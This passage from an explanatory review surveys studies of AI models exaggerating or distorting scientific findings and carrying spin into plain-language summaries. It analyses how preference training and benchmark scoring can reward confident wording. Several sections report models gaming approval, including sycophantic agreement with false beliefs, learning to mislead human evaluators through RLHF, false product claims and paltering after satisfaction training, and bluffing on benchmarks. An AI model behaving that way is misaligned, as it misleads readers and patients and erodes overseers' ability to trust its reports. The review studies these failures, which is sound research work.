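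A rewrite that is more certain than its source is unfaithful to it, but the stronger claim may still be warranted. Liao and colleagues point out that confident language does not establish that a claim is overstated. A model might strengthen a cautious sentence because other research in its training data supports the claim. Belem and colleagues tested a version of this idea by asking the models whether they supported or opposed each scientific claim, and found no meaningful relationship between the answers and the changes in certainty. They did not assess whether the stronger claims were true.

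They also applied the judge to the sentences journalists had written about the same findings. Only 23.9% of these differed in certainty from the paper, compared with 44.3% to 75.3% of the models' news sentences. The researchers warn that this is not a controlled comparison of people and models, because the journalists worked under different conditions and may have had additional context and other editorial goals. The sample may also make the journalists look more accurate than they were, because it included only findings whose news version earlier annotators had rated as a close match. This probably excluded some of the most distorted reporting, and the models' sentences were not filtered in the same way. The 23.9% figure is therefore weak evidence that models exaggerate more than journalists do.

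### Rewriting the same text repeatedly

A finding may pass through an assistant more than once, for example when a researcher polishes an abstract, a publicist turns it into a press release and a reader asks for a summary. Belem and colleagues simulated a simple version of this. They had each model paraphrase its own output up to five times and compared every version with the original.

Most of the change in scientific findings happened in the first rewrite and the rates then levelled off, but the share of X-ray sentences made more certain kept rising. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the X-ray sentences more certain after one rewrite and 40% after five, while the share made less certain stayed nearly flat for all the models. In one chain of rewrites, "there could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present".

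The X-ray sentences contained about three times as many hedges per 100 words as the scientific ones, so a model had more hedges to weaken at each step. The team suggests this may explain the difference but did not test it. No one ran the same chain with human writers, who might also strengthen a claim a little each time.

There are hints of a similar loss in published work. *SciZoom* (2026) compared machine-learning abstracts from before and after the spread of language models. Hedges such as "may" and "suggest" fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, while assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "prove" barely changed. The drop could come from authors using assistants that remove hedges, but it could also come from changes in topics, authors or reviewing habits between the two periods. If assistants are responsible, later studies of faithfulness will use abstracts that have already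 lost some of their hedges as the baseline.

### Larger models

Belem and colleagues then tested larger models from three of the companies on news rewriting and X-ray paraphrasing, the tasks with the most distortion in each field. In the table below, the decreases column is the total minus the increases.

| | News: any change | News: more certain | News: less certain | X-ray: any change | X-ray: more certain |
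|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 44.3% | 23.2% | 21.1% | 25.8% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 39.5% | 15.1% | 24.4% | 11.1% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1% | 15.1% | 31.0% | 19.0% | 16.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 49.6% | 25.2% | 29.1% | 19.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.8% | 40.1% | 26.7% | 27.0% | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7% | 31.7% | 24.0% | 27.4% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75.3% | 48.6% | 26.7% | 24.3% | 14.8% |
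| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5% | 49.9% | 19.6% | 18.6% | 15.5% |

In news rewriting, total distortion fell by 19 points across the Claude models and by about 6 points between the two Gemini models. It rose slightly for GPT, from 44.3% to 46.1%. With 397 sentences per model, a gap of 6 or 7 points could be due to chance if the samples were independent, so only the Claude result is clear.

For GPT and Gemini, changes in total distortion did not match changes in exaggeration. GPT-5.4 made news sentences more certain about a third less often than GPT-5.4 nano did, but its total stayed level because it reduced the certainty of more sentences. It now understated findings twice as often as it exaggerated them. Gemini 3.5 Flash had a lower total than the smaller Gemini model because it reduced the certainty of fewer sentences, but it exaggerated certainty just as often.

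In news rewriting, the larger models exaggerated certainty less often than the smaller ones in two families and about as often in the third. The pattern was less consistent in the X-ray results, where GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the middle models in their families, increased certainty least often and the two Gemini models did so at nearly the same rate as each other.

Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 come from successive versions as well as different size classes, and so do the two Gemini models, so newer training methods might explain the improvement in Claude. The three GPT models share a version number and give the best comparison of size. However, GPT-5.4 mini was also the judge, and a model may score its own writing more favourably, so the researchers rescored the outputs with a classifier that wasn't based on a GPT model. The classifier found lower rates of distortion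 overall, but it still rated GPT-5.4 mini's news sentences as distorted slightly less often than GPT-5.4 nano's (27.2% against 28.7%).

### Whole abstracts

Single sentences are easier to score than abstracts, but people more often give an assistant longer texts. Belem and colleagues therefore had the five original models paraphrase 500 academic abstracts and summarize each in one sentence. They chose abstracts from 2020 to be almost certain that people had written them. The judge matched each claim in the output to a claim in the abstract, then compared their certainty.

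The models changed the certainty of between 15.0% and 24.8% of the matched claims, well below the rates for single sentences. But the changes were much more one-sided. The ratio of increases to decreases ranged from 3.1 for GPT-5.4 nano to 11.3 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Even LLaMA 3.3, which was balanced on single findings, raised certainty 3.6 times as often as it lowered it.

The researchers treat these results as initial evidence, because they did not check this version of the judge against human ratings. If the judge is roughly accurate, the sentence tests understate how strongly errors lean towards exaggeration in the tasks people use AI assistants for.

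### Why temperature and prompts gave opposite results

Belem and colleagues' results on temperature and instructions seem to contradict those of Peters and Chin-Yee, who found less overgeneralization at temperature 0 and more when they asked for accuracy. Belem and colleagues found that temperature 0 raised certainty distortion by 9 to 20%, depending on the model, and that most of the additional changes were increases in certainty. They also found that added instructions reduced distortion.

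| | Peters and Chin-Yee | Belem and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Summarize an abstract or article | Rewrite one sentence |
| What counted as exaggeration | A generic, a present-tense result or a recommendation | Wording that sounds more confident |
| Who scored it | Human coders | GPT-5.4 mini |
| Temperatures compared | 0 and 0.7 | 0 and 1 |
| Length of output | Mostly up to the model | One sentence |
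| Added instruction | "Do not introduce any inaccuracies when summarizing" | Preserve the meaning, do not hallucinate, preserve the certainty |

The two measures can give opposite results for the same sentence, which may be broader than the original but less certain. One abstract in Peters and Chin-Yee's sample reported that aspirin "resulted in" more blood clots than the drug enoxaparin after hip or knee replacement. LLaMA 3.3 wrote that "the study suggests that enoxaparin is more effective". The coders counted this as broader because it turned a result about particular patients into a general statement about two drugs. A judge of certainty would probably call it weaker because it replaced "resulted in" with the hedge "suggests". Peters and Chin-Yee note that the broadened claims in their study often contained hedges.

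LLaMA 3.3 also shows that a model that does well on one measure may not do well on the other. In the first study, it broadened conclusions far more than any other model, but in the second, it increased the certainty of scientific findings as often as it decreased it.

Temperature might also work differently in the two tasks. In an ordinary summary, the most likely next word is often the one in the source, so a low temperature could keep a model closer to the original "was superior". In a paraphrase that must avoid the source's phrases, or a sentence in the style of a newspaper, the most likely word may be a common, confident one such as "shows". This would explain both results, but neither team tested it. The estimate for summaries is also based on only 400 of the 4,300 abstract summaries, whereas Belem and colleagues reran the same scientific sentences at both settings. There is no good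 reason to expect that a temperature of 0 will prevent exaggeration in general.

A prompt about "certainty" is more specific than one about "inaccuracies", but this only partly explains why their effects differ. Belem and colleagues added their three instructions cumulatively. One of them, "do not hallucinate", is about as vague as the request that backfired for Peters and Chin-Yee, yet it did not backfire here. Together with the instruction to preserve meaning, it reduced increases and decreases in certainty proportionally, so the remaining errors were as one-sided as before.

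Length may explain why, since a one-sentence summary has no room for the broad statements that a longer one might contain. The models also differed, apart from LLaMA 3.3, and newer ones may follow such instructions better.

Only the last instruction, "Preserve the degree of certainty in the original text", removed the bias towards greater certainty.

| Average across five models | No added instruction | All three instructions |
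|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases that changed in certainty | 50.6% | 40.1% |
| News sentences that changed in certainty | 64.3% | 41.9% |

In paraphrases, the share that became more certain fell from 26.7% to 19.4%, so increases and decreases were about equal. Still, around 40% of the rewrites did not match their source's level of certainty. The instruction would help someone who cares about the average tone of many rewrites, such as a news service editor, more than it would help a patient reading one sentence about one scan.

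This agrees with Maida and colleagues' finding that GPT-5.2 worded medical advice better when told which quality to match. No one seems to have properly tested the conflict yet, which would require scoring the same outputs for both scope and certainty, at several temperatures and with both kinds of instruction.

### Spin that is already in the source

The rewriting tests are based on the assumption that the source is worth preserving. Yun and colleagues studied misleading sources, using 30 abstracts that emphasized a cancer treatment's benefits even though the trial had found no significant difference in its main outcomes. Boutron and other researchers had written a neutral version of each abstract, within 25 words of the original's length, for a 2014 experiment with human experts. They had also replaced the drugs' names with labels such as "treatment A". Yun and colleagues gave both versions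 of each abstract to 22 models.

In the first test, models judged whether each abstract contained spin. They were right 67% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 97% and GPT-4o mini 85%, but a few models gave the same answer for every abstract. Models with specialist medical training averaged 63%, no better than general models with openly available parameters (64%).

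Next, the researchers asked each model to rate from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. The experts in the 2014 study had answered the same question.

| | How much higher the rating was for the abstract with spin |
|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.71 points |
| Average of 22 models | 3.38 points |

Spin influenced every model, including those best at detecting it, more than it influenced the experts. A model could therefore recognize spin when asked about it and still rate the treatment too highly when asked only about the treatment.

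Even an ideal reader might rate the two versions differently, because some neutral versions also corrected the numbers. One abstract with spin, about a procedure for detecting abnormal cervical cells, reported detection rates of 14.4% and 11.4% for a subgroup of women, using a one-sided statistical test that made significance easier to reach. The neutral version gave the rates for everyone, 21.8% and 19.9%, which did not differ significantly. A reader who saw only the first version could reasonably have rated the procedure higher. But the experts saw the same pairs and changed their ratings far less than the models did, so the corrected numbers can't explain most of the gap between them.

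### Carrying spin into plain language

Yun and colleagues also asked all 22 models to rewrite the abstracts for a ten- or eleven-year-old. They then had three of the models rate the treatments from these simplified versions alone. Treatments scored higher when the simplified text came from an abstract with spin, by 2.47 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the rater, 3.59 with GPT-4o mini and 4.32 with OpenBioLLM 70B. These gaps were close to those for the original abstracts, so simplification did not remove the spin, though the researchers could not tell whether it added any.

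This leaves a reporting gap, the difference between how often a model judges something correctly when asked directly and how often it states that judgment plainly in an ordinary answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified spin almost perfectly, but simplified abstracts still contained it. A parent or patient who reads one of these abstracts cannot tell that the main result was not significant.

Only models rated the simplified texts, and the results depended more on which model did the rating than on which model wrote the text. The results are therefore better evidence that spin survives simplification than of how much it would mislead a patient. Spin might affect human readers even more, because easier texts made people more confident in their own judgment in the readability experiments.

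However, models do not write in plain language by default. In *Not too long do read*, Lyu and Ke (2025) had five open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) write very short summaries of 35,621 abstracts, mostly in biology and medicine. They compared these with summaries that researchers had written for reading lists.

| | Estimated US school grade needed to read it | Words not in the abstract |
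|---|---|---|
| Researchers' summaries | 15.3 | 46% |
| Models' summaries | 18.1 to 23.8 | 33 to 40% |
| Original abstracts | 16.2 | n/a |

The models' summaries were harder to read than the abstracts, and they reused more of the abstracts' words than the researchers did. The Flesch-Kincaid grade formula rates long sentences as harder to read, and the models tended to write long sentences. The task was also to summarize for other researchers. Lyu and Ke did not measure exaggeration, but their results suggest that simpler wording is unlikely to explain the broad conclusions models write when nobody has asked for plain language.

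### Asking a model to look for spin first

Yun and colleagues tried three ways to reduce the effect of spin on the ratings. They told the model whether the abstract contained spin, showed it its own earlier answer to that question, or had it check for spin and then rate the treatment in a single response. They later repeated the tests on 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, with neutral versions that GPT-4o wrote.

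| How much higher models rated the abstract with spin | Cancer abstracts | Other abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 3.38 | 1.99 |
| With the correct answer about spin | 1.94 | 1.05 |
| With the model's own earlier answer | 2.59 | 2.00 |
| Check for spin, then rate | 1.14 | Some reduction, but less than for cancer |

On the cancer abstracts, checking for spin first brought the models close to the experts' 0.71. On the other set, it helped less, and giving models their own earlier answers did not help, possibly because they detected spin less accurately there, averaging 60%. The neutral versions in that set may also have been worse, because GPT-4o wrote them without an expert's help.

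The check could also make a model give lower ratings in general, whether or not an abstract contains spin. For the cervical test, GPT-4o mini's ratings fell from 7 to 4 for the abstract with spin and from 3 to 2 for the neutral one. This is only one example, and most of the drop was for the abstract with spin, as it should have been. More importantly, Yun and colleagues tried these prompts only on the ratings, so whether the prompts would keep spin out of a plain-language summary is untested. Most of the 22 models also date from 2023 and 2024, and spin may affect newer ones less.

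### A newsroom's judgment of ChatGPT

Ratings and classifiers can measure how wording changed, but not whether a professional would publish the result. The press team at the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which publishes *Science*, spent about a year testing this. Abigail Eisenstadt, who led the test, described it in *Why Science's press team won't be using AI to write releases* (The Last Word on Nothing) and *What a 'Science' magazine experiment says about the future of AI* (Grammar Girl).

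The team, SciPak, sends reporters a weekly press package of short summaries of new papers. From around the start of 2024, it chose up to two papers a week that its writers had already covered, about 64 in all. ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, summarized each paper in response to three prompts: a general request in lay language, a more precise one, and one that followed the team's own template. The writer who had covered the paper then compared ChatGPT's versions with the published summary, and rated them from 1 to 5 on how compelling they were and how well they would fit into the press package. The average scores were between 2 and 3.

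Eisenstadt told The Last Word on Nothing that ChatGPT confused correlation with causation several times. For a paper that found a correlation between higher body mass index in childhood and schizophrenia, which disappeared in adulthood, ChatGPT proposed the headline "Childhood obesity increases schizophrenia risk, new study finds". This headline moves the claim from level 1 to level 3 on the causal scale. Coders found the same error in a third of university press releases on correlational research. ChatGPT also called so many studies "groundbreaking" that the team eventually added an instruction to stop, which was the only change it made to the prompts.

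ChatGPT did better with review articles and commentaries. According to Eisenstadt, this was because their authors had already interpreted the research for a wider audience, so the model only had to restate it. In her terms, it could "transcribe" a study but not "translate" it, meaning it did not explain how a result fitted into its field.

The writers knew which summaries came from ChatGPT and were comparing them with their own work, while people were debating whether such tools would replace writers. Eisenstadt acknowledged this bias. She chose not to blind the comparison partly because of the team's workload, and partly because a writer who knows the paper will notice if a summary leaves out the sample size or the fact that the subjects were mice. The team also chose some papers because they were technical or controversial. Neither interview gives a count of exaggerated summaries. The scores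 are therefore an informed editorial opinion and can't be compared with error rates from the controlled studies.

The tests are also out of date. As Eisenstadt told Grammar Girl, the team used basic prompts and did not test any reasoning models (models that work through a problem before answering), and OpenAI has since replaced the versions it used. She had no plans to repeat the test. But her objection to the schizophrenia headline does not depend on the model. An editor would have to read the paper's methods to discover that the headline was wrong, so the summary would have saved no time.

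## How training could reward stronger claims

Peters and Chin-Yee found that most of the newer models they tested broadened conclusions more than older ones did. They suggest two possible explanations, which they did not test. One is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a model on something new damages a skill it already had. The other is that developers train assistants to be helpful, and raters may favour answers that sound confident and apply widely. Hedged answers, or precise but complicated ones, would then score lower, and training would make them rarer.

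If forgetting were the cause, models should fail to preserve a finding's scope and certainty even when a user asks them to. But GPT-5.2 worded clinical advice much better once Maida and colleagues told it which quality to match, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could recognize spin that remained in its plain-language versions. These models had much of the skill but did not use it by default. Forgetting could still explain part of the problem, since Belem and colleagues' instruction to preserve certainty only partly worked.

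A better test would compare the same model before and after fine-tuning. If it became worse both at identifying a paper's limitations when asked and at including them in summaries, forgetting would be the more likely cause. If it identified them as well as before but left them out of summaries more often, the more likely cause would be what training rewarded.

Peters and Chin-Yee cite one result in favour of the second explanation. ChatGPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released only as a research preview, broadened conclusions less than ChatGPT-4o. They reason that a model still in development should do this less than a finished product. This is weak support because it rests on one model, and we can't tell from the word "preview" how much preference training that model had received. Anthropic also uses preference training, yet none of its Claude models produced summaries that differed significantly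 from the abstracts in how broadly they stated conclusions. If preference training causes overgeneralization, the effect must depend on what the raters reward.

### From raters' choices to a reward

Developers commonly fit a reward model to raters' choices with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each answer a reward *r* and assumes that raters choose answer A over answer B with probability

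P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

If the two rewards are equal, the probability is one half. Rearranging the formula gives

*r*(A) − *r*(B) = ln(P ÷ (1 − P))

The difference in reward is therefore the natural logarithm of the odds that raters choose A.

Preference training then adjusts the assistant so that its answers earn more reward, usually with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let π₀(*y*) be the probability that the starting model gives answer *y*, and π(*y*) the probability after training. The aim is to maximize

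average reward − β × Σ π(*y*) ln(π(*y*) ÷ π₀(*y*))

The sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ more. A small β reduces the penalty for this divergence, so the reward has more influence.

The solution is

π*(*y*) = π₀(*y*) × e^(*r*(*y*)/β) ÷ Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute π* into the objective, which becomes β ln Z minus β times the divergence of π from π*. The first term is fixed, and the divergence is smallest when π equals π*. After ideal training, then, an answer's probability is proportional to its starting probability times exp(*r*/β).

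*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) used this result to study how assistants come to agree with users' false beliefs. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is preference training with human raters. The same mathematics applies to any trait that raters favour, including leaving out hedges. (The paper's β is the inverse of the one used here.)

### An invented example

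Suppose a paper reports that a drug "may reduce" relapses. Before preference training, an assistant drops the "may" from 20% of its summaries, which are otherwise identical. Raters who have not read the paper choose the version without "may" 60% of the time. Both numbers are invented.

Raters' mild preference for summaries without the hedge gives a reward difference of ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.405. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of dropping the hedge by e^(0.405/0.1) = 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. The odds rise from 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25 to about 14.4, so the assistant drops the hedge in about 94% of summaries, up from 20%.

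The result depends heavily on β.

| β | Factor by which the odds rise | Summaries that drop the hedge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 36% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 94% |
| 0.05 | 3,325 | 99.9% |

Now suppose that some raters check the paper, see the "may", and choose the unhedged version only 10% of the time. If these raters make a share *s* of the comparisons, the overall probability of choosing the unhedged version is 0.6(1 − *s*) + 0.1*s*, or 0.6 − 0.5*s*. At *s* = 0.2 this probability is one half, so the reward difference is zero and training no longer favors the unhedged version.

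| Comparisons in which the rater checks the paper | Raters choosing the unhedged version | Summaries that drop the hedge (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 94% |
| 10% | 55% | 65% |
| 20% | 50% | 20% |
| 30% | 45% | 3% |

Checking one comparison in five is enough here only because the raters who do the checking seldom choose the unhedged version. If they chose it 40% of the time, half of the comparisons would need checking.

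The final rate also depends on the starting rate. If the assistant had dropped the hedge in only 1 summary in 10,000, the same 58-fold increase in the odds would bring the rate to about 0.6%. Shapira and colleagues make a similar point about sycophancy, that the reward has very little to amplify if a model almost never agrees with a false belief before preference training.

A simple count of raters' choices can also mislead. Shapira and colleagues prove that, under weak optimization, the direction of change depends on the average log-odds across pairs of answers, so a few pairs with near-unanimous choices can outweigh many with mild preferences. Suppose raters chose the unhedged version 60% of the time in nine pairs of summaries and 1% of the time in a tenth. The unhedged version would win 54% of all comparisons, but its average reward would be slightly lower than the hedged version's.

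Actual training only approximates this idealized case. Reward models learn from limited data, assistants cannot represent every possible distribution of answers, and raters judge many qualities at once. The example shows that a small preference can have a large effect, but not how large the effect is in any product.

Shapira and colleagues tested the predicted direction for sycophancy. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. When the researchers generated several new answers and kept the one with the highest score, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the others. Overall, though, a model that had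 gone through preference training agreed with false beliefs more often than the version before it.

### What raters and reward models favour

The example assumes that raters prefer unhedged text. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of this preference by comparing GPT-3 and LLaMA 2 models, which developers have since replaced, at different stages of training. Before preference training, the models expressed uncertainty more often than emphatic certainty, and afterwards the pattern reversed.

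The researchers then scored answers to questions about capital cities with a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project.

| Type of answer | Example | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | "It's Nouakchott" | 4.03 |
| Emphatic | "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott" | 0.82 |
| Uncertain | "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott" | −1.86 |

Human raters showed a much smaller bias than that reward model. In the datasets of human choices used to train it, expressions of uncertainty appeared in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose uncertain answers 9% less often than plain ones. But they also chose plain answers 9% more often than emphatic ones, so they did not generally prefer answers that sounded more certain.

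A preference for plain statements over hedged ones is enough to make summaries exaggerate findings, because deleting "may" turns a hedged claim into a plain statement. Readers also treat plain statements as confident. When Zhou and colleagues ran a trivia game, participants relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones.

If the 9% gap means that raters chose the plain version in 54.5% of comparisons, the formula with β = 0.1 would raise the invented 20% rate to about 60%. The gap may overstate the bias against hedging itself, because the comparison did not adjust for the quality of the answers, and writers who hedge may be wrong more often.

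Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) controlled for this when they tested newer reward models in *One Bias After Another*. They took questions with known answers and wrote both correct and incorrect answers in two forms, one direct and one beginning "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". A good reward model should rank direct correct answers highest and direct incorrect answers lowest, with hedged answers in between. All five reward models instead gave incorrect answers higher scores when they were direct. Hedging the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at choosing it over an incorrect one by an average of 22.6%.

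The five models included the OpenAssistant model from the 2024 study and the top-scoring model on RewardBench 2, a broad test of reward models. The bias therefore also occurs in newer systems.

Fein and colleagues also found that attempts to correct one bias can create another. Older reward models favoured long answers, so developers trained newer ones not to. Several of the newer ones penalize length so much that they sometimes score an incorrect solution to a math problem above a long correct one. If the same happened with summaries, each dose, duration or null result that a summary included would lower its reward. However, the long solutions averaged 477 words, and nobody has shown that adding a few words to a summary would have this effect.

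The uncertainty in these experiments also differs from that in a research summary, because "I'm not entirely sure" expresses doubt about one's own answer, while "may reduce" describes what the researchers found. People seem to value caution about findings, since most of Peters and colleagues' participants preferred "this study suggests" to a plain generic statement, and caveats did not make Bott and colleagues' news stories less interesting. These results are evidence against the idea that raters generally dislike cautious science, although people who compare wordings directly may choose more carefully than a rater who has many answers to judge.

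ChatGPT-5, however, chose the generic about half the time. Developers who use a similar model as a rater might introduce a preference that most human raters do not have.

### Learning to win approval

A biased reward matters only if the assistant picks up the bias in training. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a small LLaMA 2 model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers. They then gave people access to the story and three minutes to judge whether each answer was correct.

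After training, people approved 6.0 to 9.4 percentage points more of the answers, depending on the reward model, but correctness barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one of the reward models.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, published on ICLR Blogposts, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the original study's code. They report that the code never gave the reward model the story and cut the assistant's copy so short that about 86 to 88% of the questions could not be answered from it. The assistant could hardly learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could not identify correct answers, so training could improve little except how persuasive the arguments sounded.

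Chandna and colleagues reran one version of the experiment with the full story, a newer Llama model and instructions to reason before answering. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they shortened and withheld the story again but kept the other changes, the model did little better than chance. Access to the story therefore mattered a great deal. But even without it, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so one of the other changes must explain that difference. They did not repeat the human study, and they accept that optimizing for approval can give models an incentive to mislead.

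The flawed setup closely resembles training in which raters score summaries without opening the paper, because both can reward only how convincing the text sounds. It is a poor model of careful training.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer example of how rewarding approval can make an assistant's claims depend less on the information it has. It follows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt in defining bullshit as speech produced with indifference to the truth. In a simulated shop, a customer wanted a product with a certain feature. The assistant's product data confirmed that the product had the feature, ruled it out, or didn't mention it. The researchers compared a small Llama 3 model before and after preference training for immediate customer satisfaction.

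| Feature in the assistant's data | Claimed it was present, before training | Claimed it was present, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not mentioned | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The researchers also asked the models about the same matters in multiple-choice questions and used the probability of each option to estimate the model's internal belief. Their Bullshit Index is 1 minus the absolute correlation between these beliefs and the model's claims, so 0 means that claims follow beliefs closely and 1 means that they are unrelated. Training raised the index by 0.285. The reporting gap widened mainly because the models reported their beliefs less faithfully, rather than because those beliefs became less accurate. This is evidence against forgetting as the explanation, at least for simple facts about products.

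An AI judge found that paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, increased by 57.8% after training. A favourable dulaglutide summary that omits the null BMI result could mislead in a similar way. But vague qualifiers, such as saying a product "may" help in "some" cases, also increased, by 26.8%, so training for approval does not always remove hedges. A trained model may hedge and mislead in the same answer.

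The size of the effect probably depends on the setting. The same kinds of misleading language increased by only about 8 to 10% in 2,400 other scenarios, where assistants gave recommendations or expert guidance. The trained models were also small. A customer's immediate satisfaction is an especially poor guide to whether a claim about a product is true.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Some of the pressure towards confidence may come from automatic tests rather than human raters. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns none. Guessing gives a higher average score however small *p* is, so developers who optimize models for these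 scores may teach them to bluff.

Penalizing wrong answers reduces the incentive to guess. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *k* points, and declining to answer scores 0, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) points on average. This is positive only when *p* is greater than *k* ÷ (1 + *k*), so with a penalty of 3 points, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% confident. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers should change the scoring of the main benchmarks, because adding a few hallucination tests would not outweigh all the existing tests that reward guessing.

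This argument only partly explains exaggerated summaries. An assistant that has the abstract does not need to guess the dose or duration. Bluffs on factual questions also tend to be too specific, such as giving an exact birthday when the model should have said "sometime in autumn". Overgeneralized summaries are not specific enough. Right-or-wrong grading could encourage a confident tone that carries over into summaries, but no one has tested this.

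### Where capability enters

Capability does not appear in the formula, but it can affect how close training gets to the optimum. A more capable model may be better at finding whatever earns reward, which would have much the same effect as lowering β in the invented example. Stronger optimization amplifies even a slight preference among raters, so the assistant drops more hedges if they favour unhedged summaries and keeps more if they favour hedged ones. The formula therefore does not show that greater capability must reduce faithfulness.

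Strong optimization gives extra weight to the few answers with the highest rewards. Shapira and colleagues show that these answers can reverse the direction in which training changes an assistant's behavior. An assistant might exaggerate more even if faithful summaries earn more reward on average, because a few exaggerated ones earn exceptionally high rewards.

Selecting the best of several answers can amplify the effect of even a tiny difference in reward. Suppose the assistant drops the hedge in 20% of summaries, and the reward model always scores summaries without the hedge slightly higher. If a developer keeps the highest-scoring of 16 summaries, the chance that it lacks the hedge is 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or about 97%. The size of the advantage doesn't matter, because selection depends only on the ranking.

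Capable models may also write text that is harder to check. In the invented example, if raters checked 25% of the comparisons, the rate of dropped hedges would stay at about 8%. If longer and more technical summaries reduced checking to 10%, the rate would rise to 65% without any change in the raters' preferences. The programming part of Wen and colleagues' experiment gives limited support. After training, the model wrote less readable programs, and the rate at which people accepted incorrect ones rose by 18.3 percentage points. But Chandna and colleagues note that the limit on program length may itself have encouraged dense code.

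More capable models can also make better raters. Fein and colleagues tested two reward models trained with the same pipeline from Qwen models of different sizes. On questions that each model could otherwise answer correctly, the 0.6-billion-parameter model favoured a wrong answer suggested by the user 43% of the time, compared with 24% for the 8-billion-parameter model. A capable AI rater could also read the full paper before every comparison, which few people would have time to do.

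Evidence about assistants is mixed. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier studies in which larger models tended to be more sycophantic. Liang and colleagues found that asking models to reason step by step increased empty rhetoric and paltering (misleading with true statements), although most models used fewer vague qualifiers. In GPT-4o mini, empty rhetoric rose by 20.9% and paltering by 11.5%. But according to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than earlier models, especially when it reasons. Reasoning may help a model get facts right without making it report them more candidly.

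Right-or-wrong grading also affects how capability is measured. Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 of 100 four-option questions without guessing. One leaves the other 40 blank and scores 60. The other guesses on those 40 and scores about 70, so it appears more capable although it isn't. Part of any correlation between benchmark scores and overconfidence could therefore come from the scoring method.

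### Rewarding calibration and faithfulness

Training can also make models more accurate. Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which preference training reduced some false statements, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Preference training can therefore reduce some errors while making others more convincing.

Fein and colleagues measured the effect of correcting the reward itself. They recorded the reward model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, for hedged and direct versions of the same answers. The difference between the two averages gave a direction *p* that represents hedging. They scaled *p* to length 1 and subtracted the part of each new set of activations *h* that lay along it:

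*h*′ = *h* − α(*p* · *h*)*p*

Here α is the strength of the correction, and setting α to 1 removes that part completely. With the full correction, all five reward models became less likely to penalize hedged answers, including correct ones. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

In a second test, the researchers labeled answers as having low, medium or high confidence. They used a similar correction, then checked how well the labels with the highest reward matched the answers' correctness.

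| Reward model | Correlation before correction | Half strength | Full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The full correction more than doubled the correlation for the larger Qwen model but sharply reduced it for both Llama models, where the correction seems to have removed useful information along with the bias. Developers would therefore need to adjust the correction for each reward model. Fein and colleagues did not train an assistant with the corrected rewards, so the effect on summaries is unknown.

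Well-placed hedges would help users. In one version of Zhou and colleagues' trivia game, the assistant sounded certain only when it was right and uncertain only when it was wrong, and participants correctly decided whether to rely on it 97% of the time. In another version, the assistant gave five confident wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. Participants' accuracy fell to 76% in the affected rounds and recovered only to 86% later, even though the assistant had stopped making such errors.

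Simply rewarding more hedges would not produce this benefit, because current models do not use hedges consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how often the new answers did not contradict the sentence. They then averaged these estimates for each hedge.

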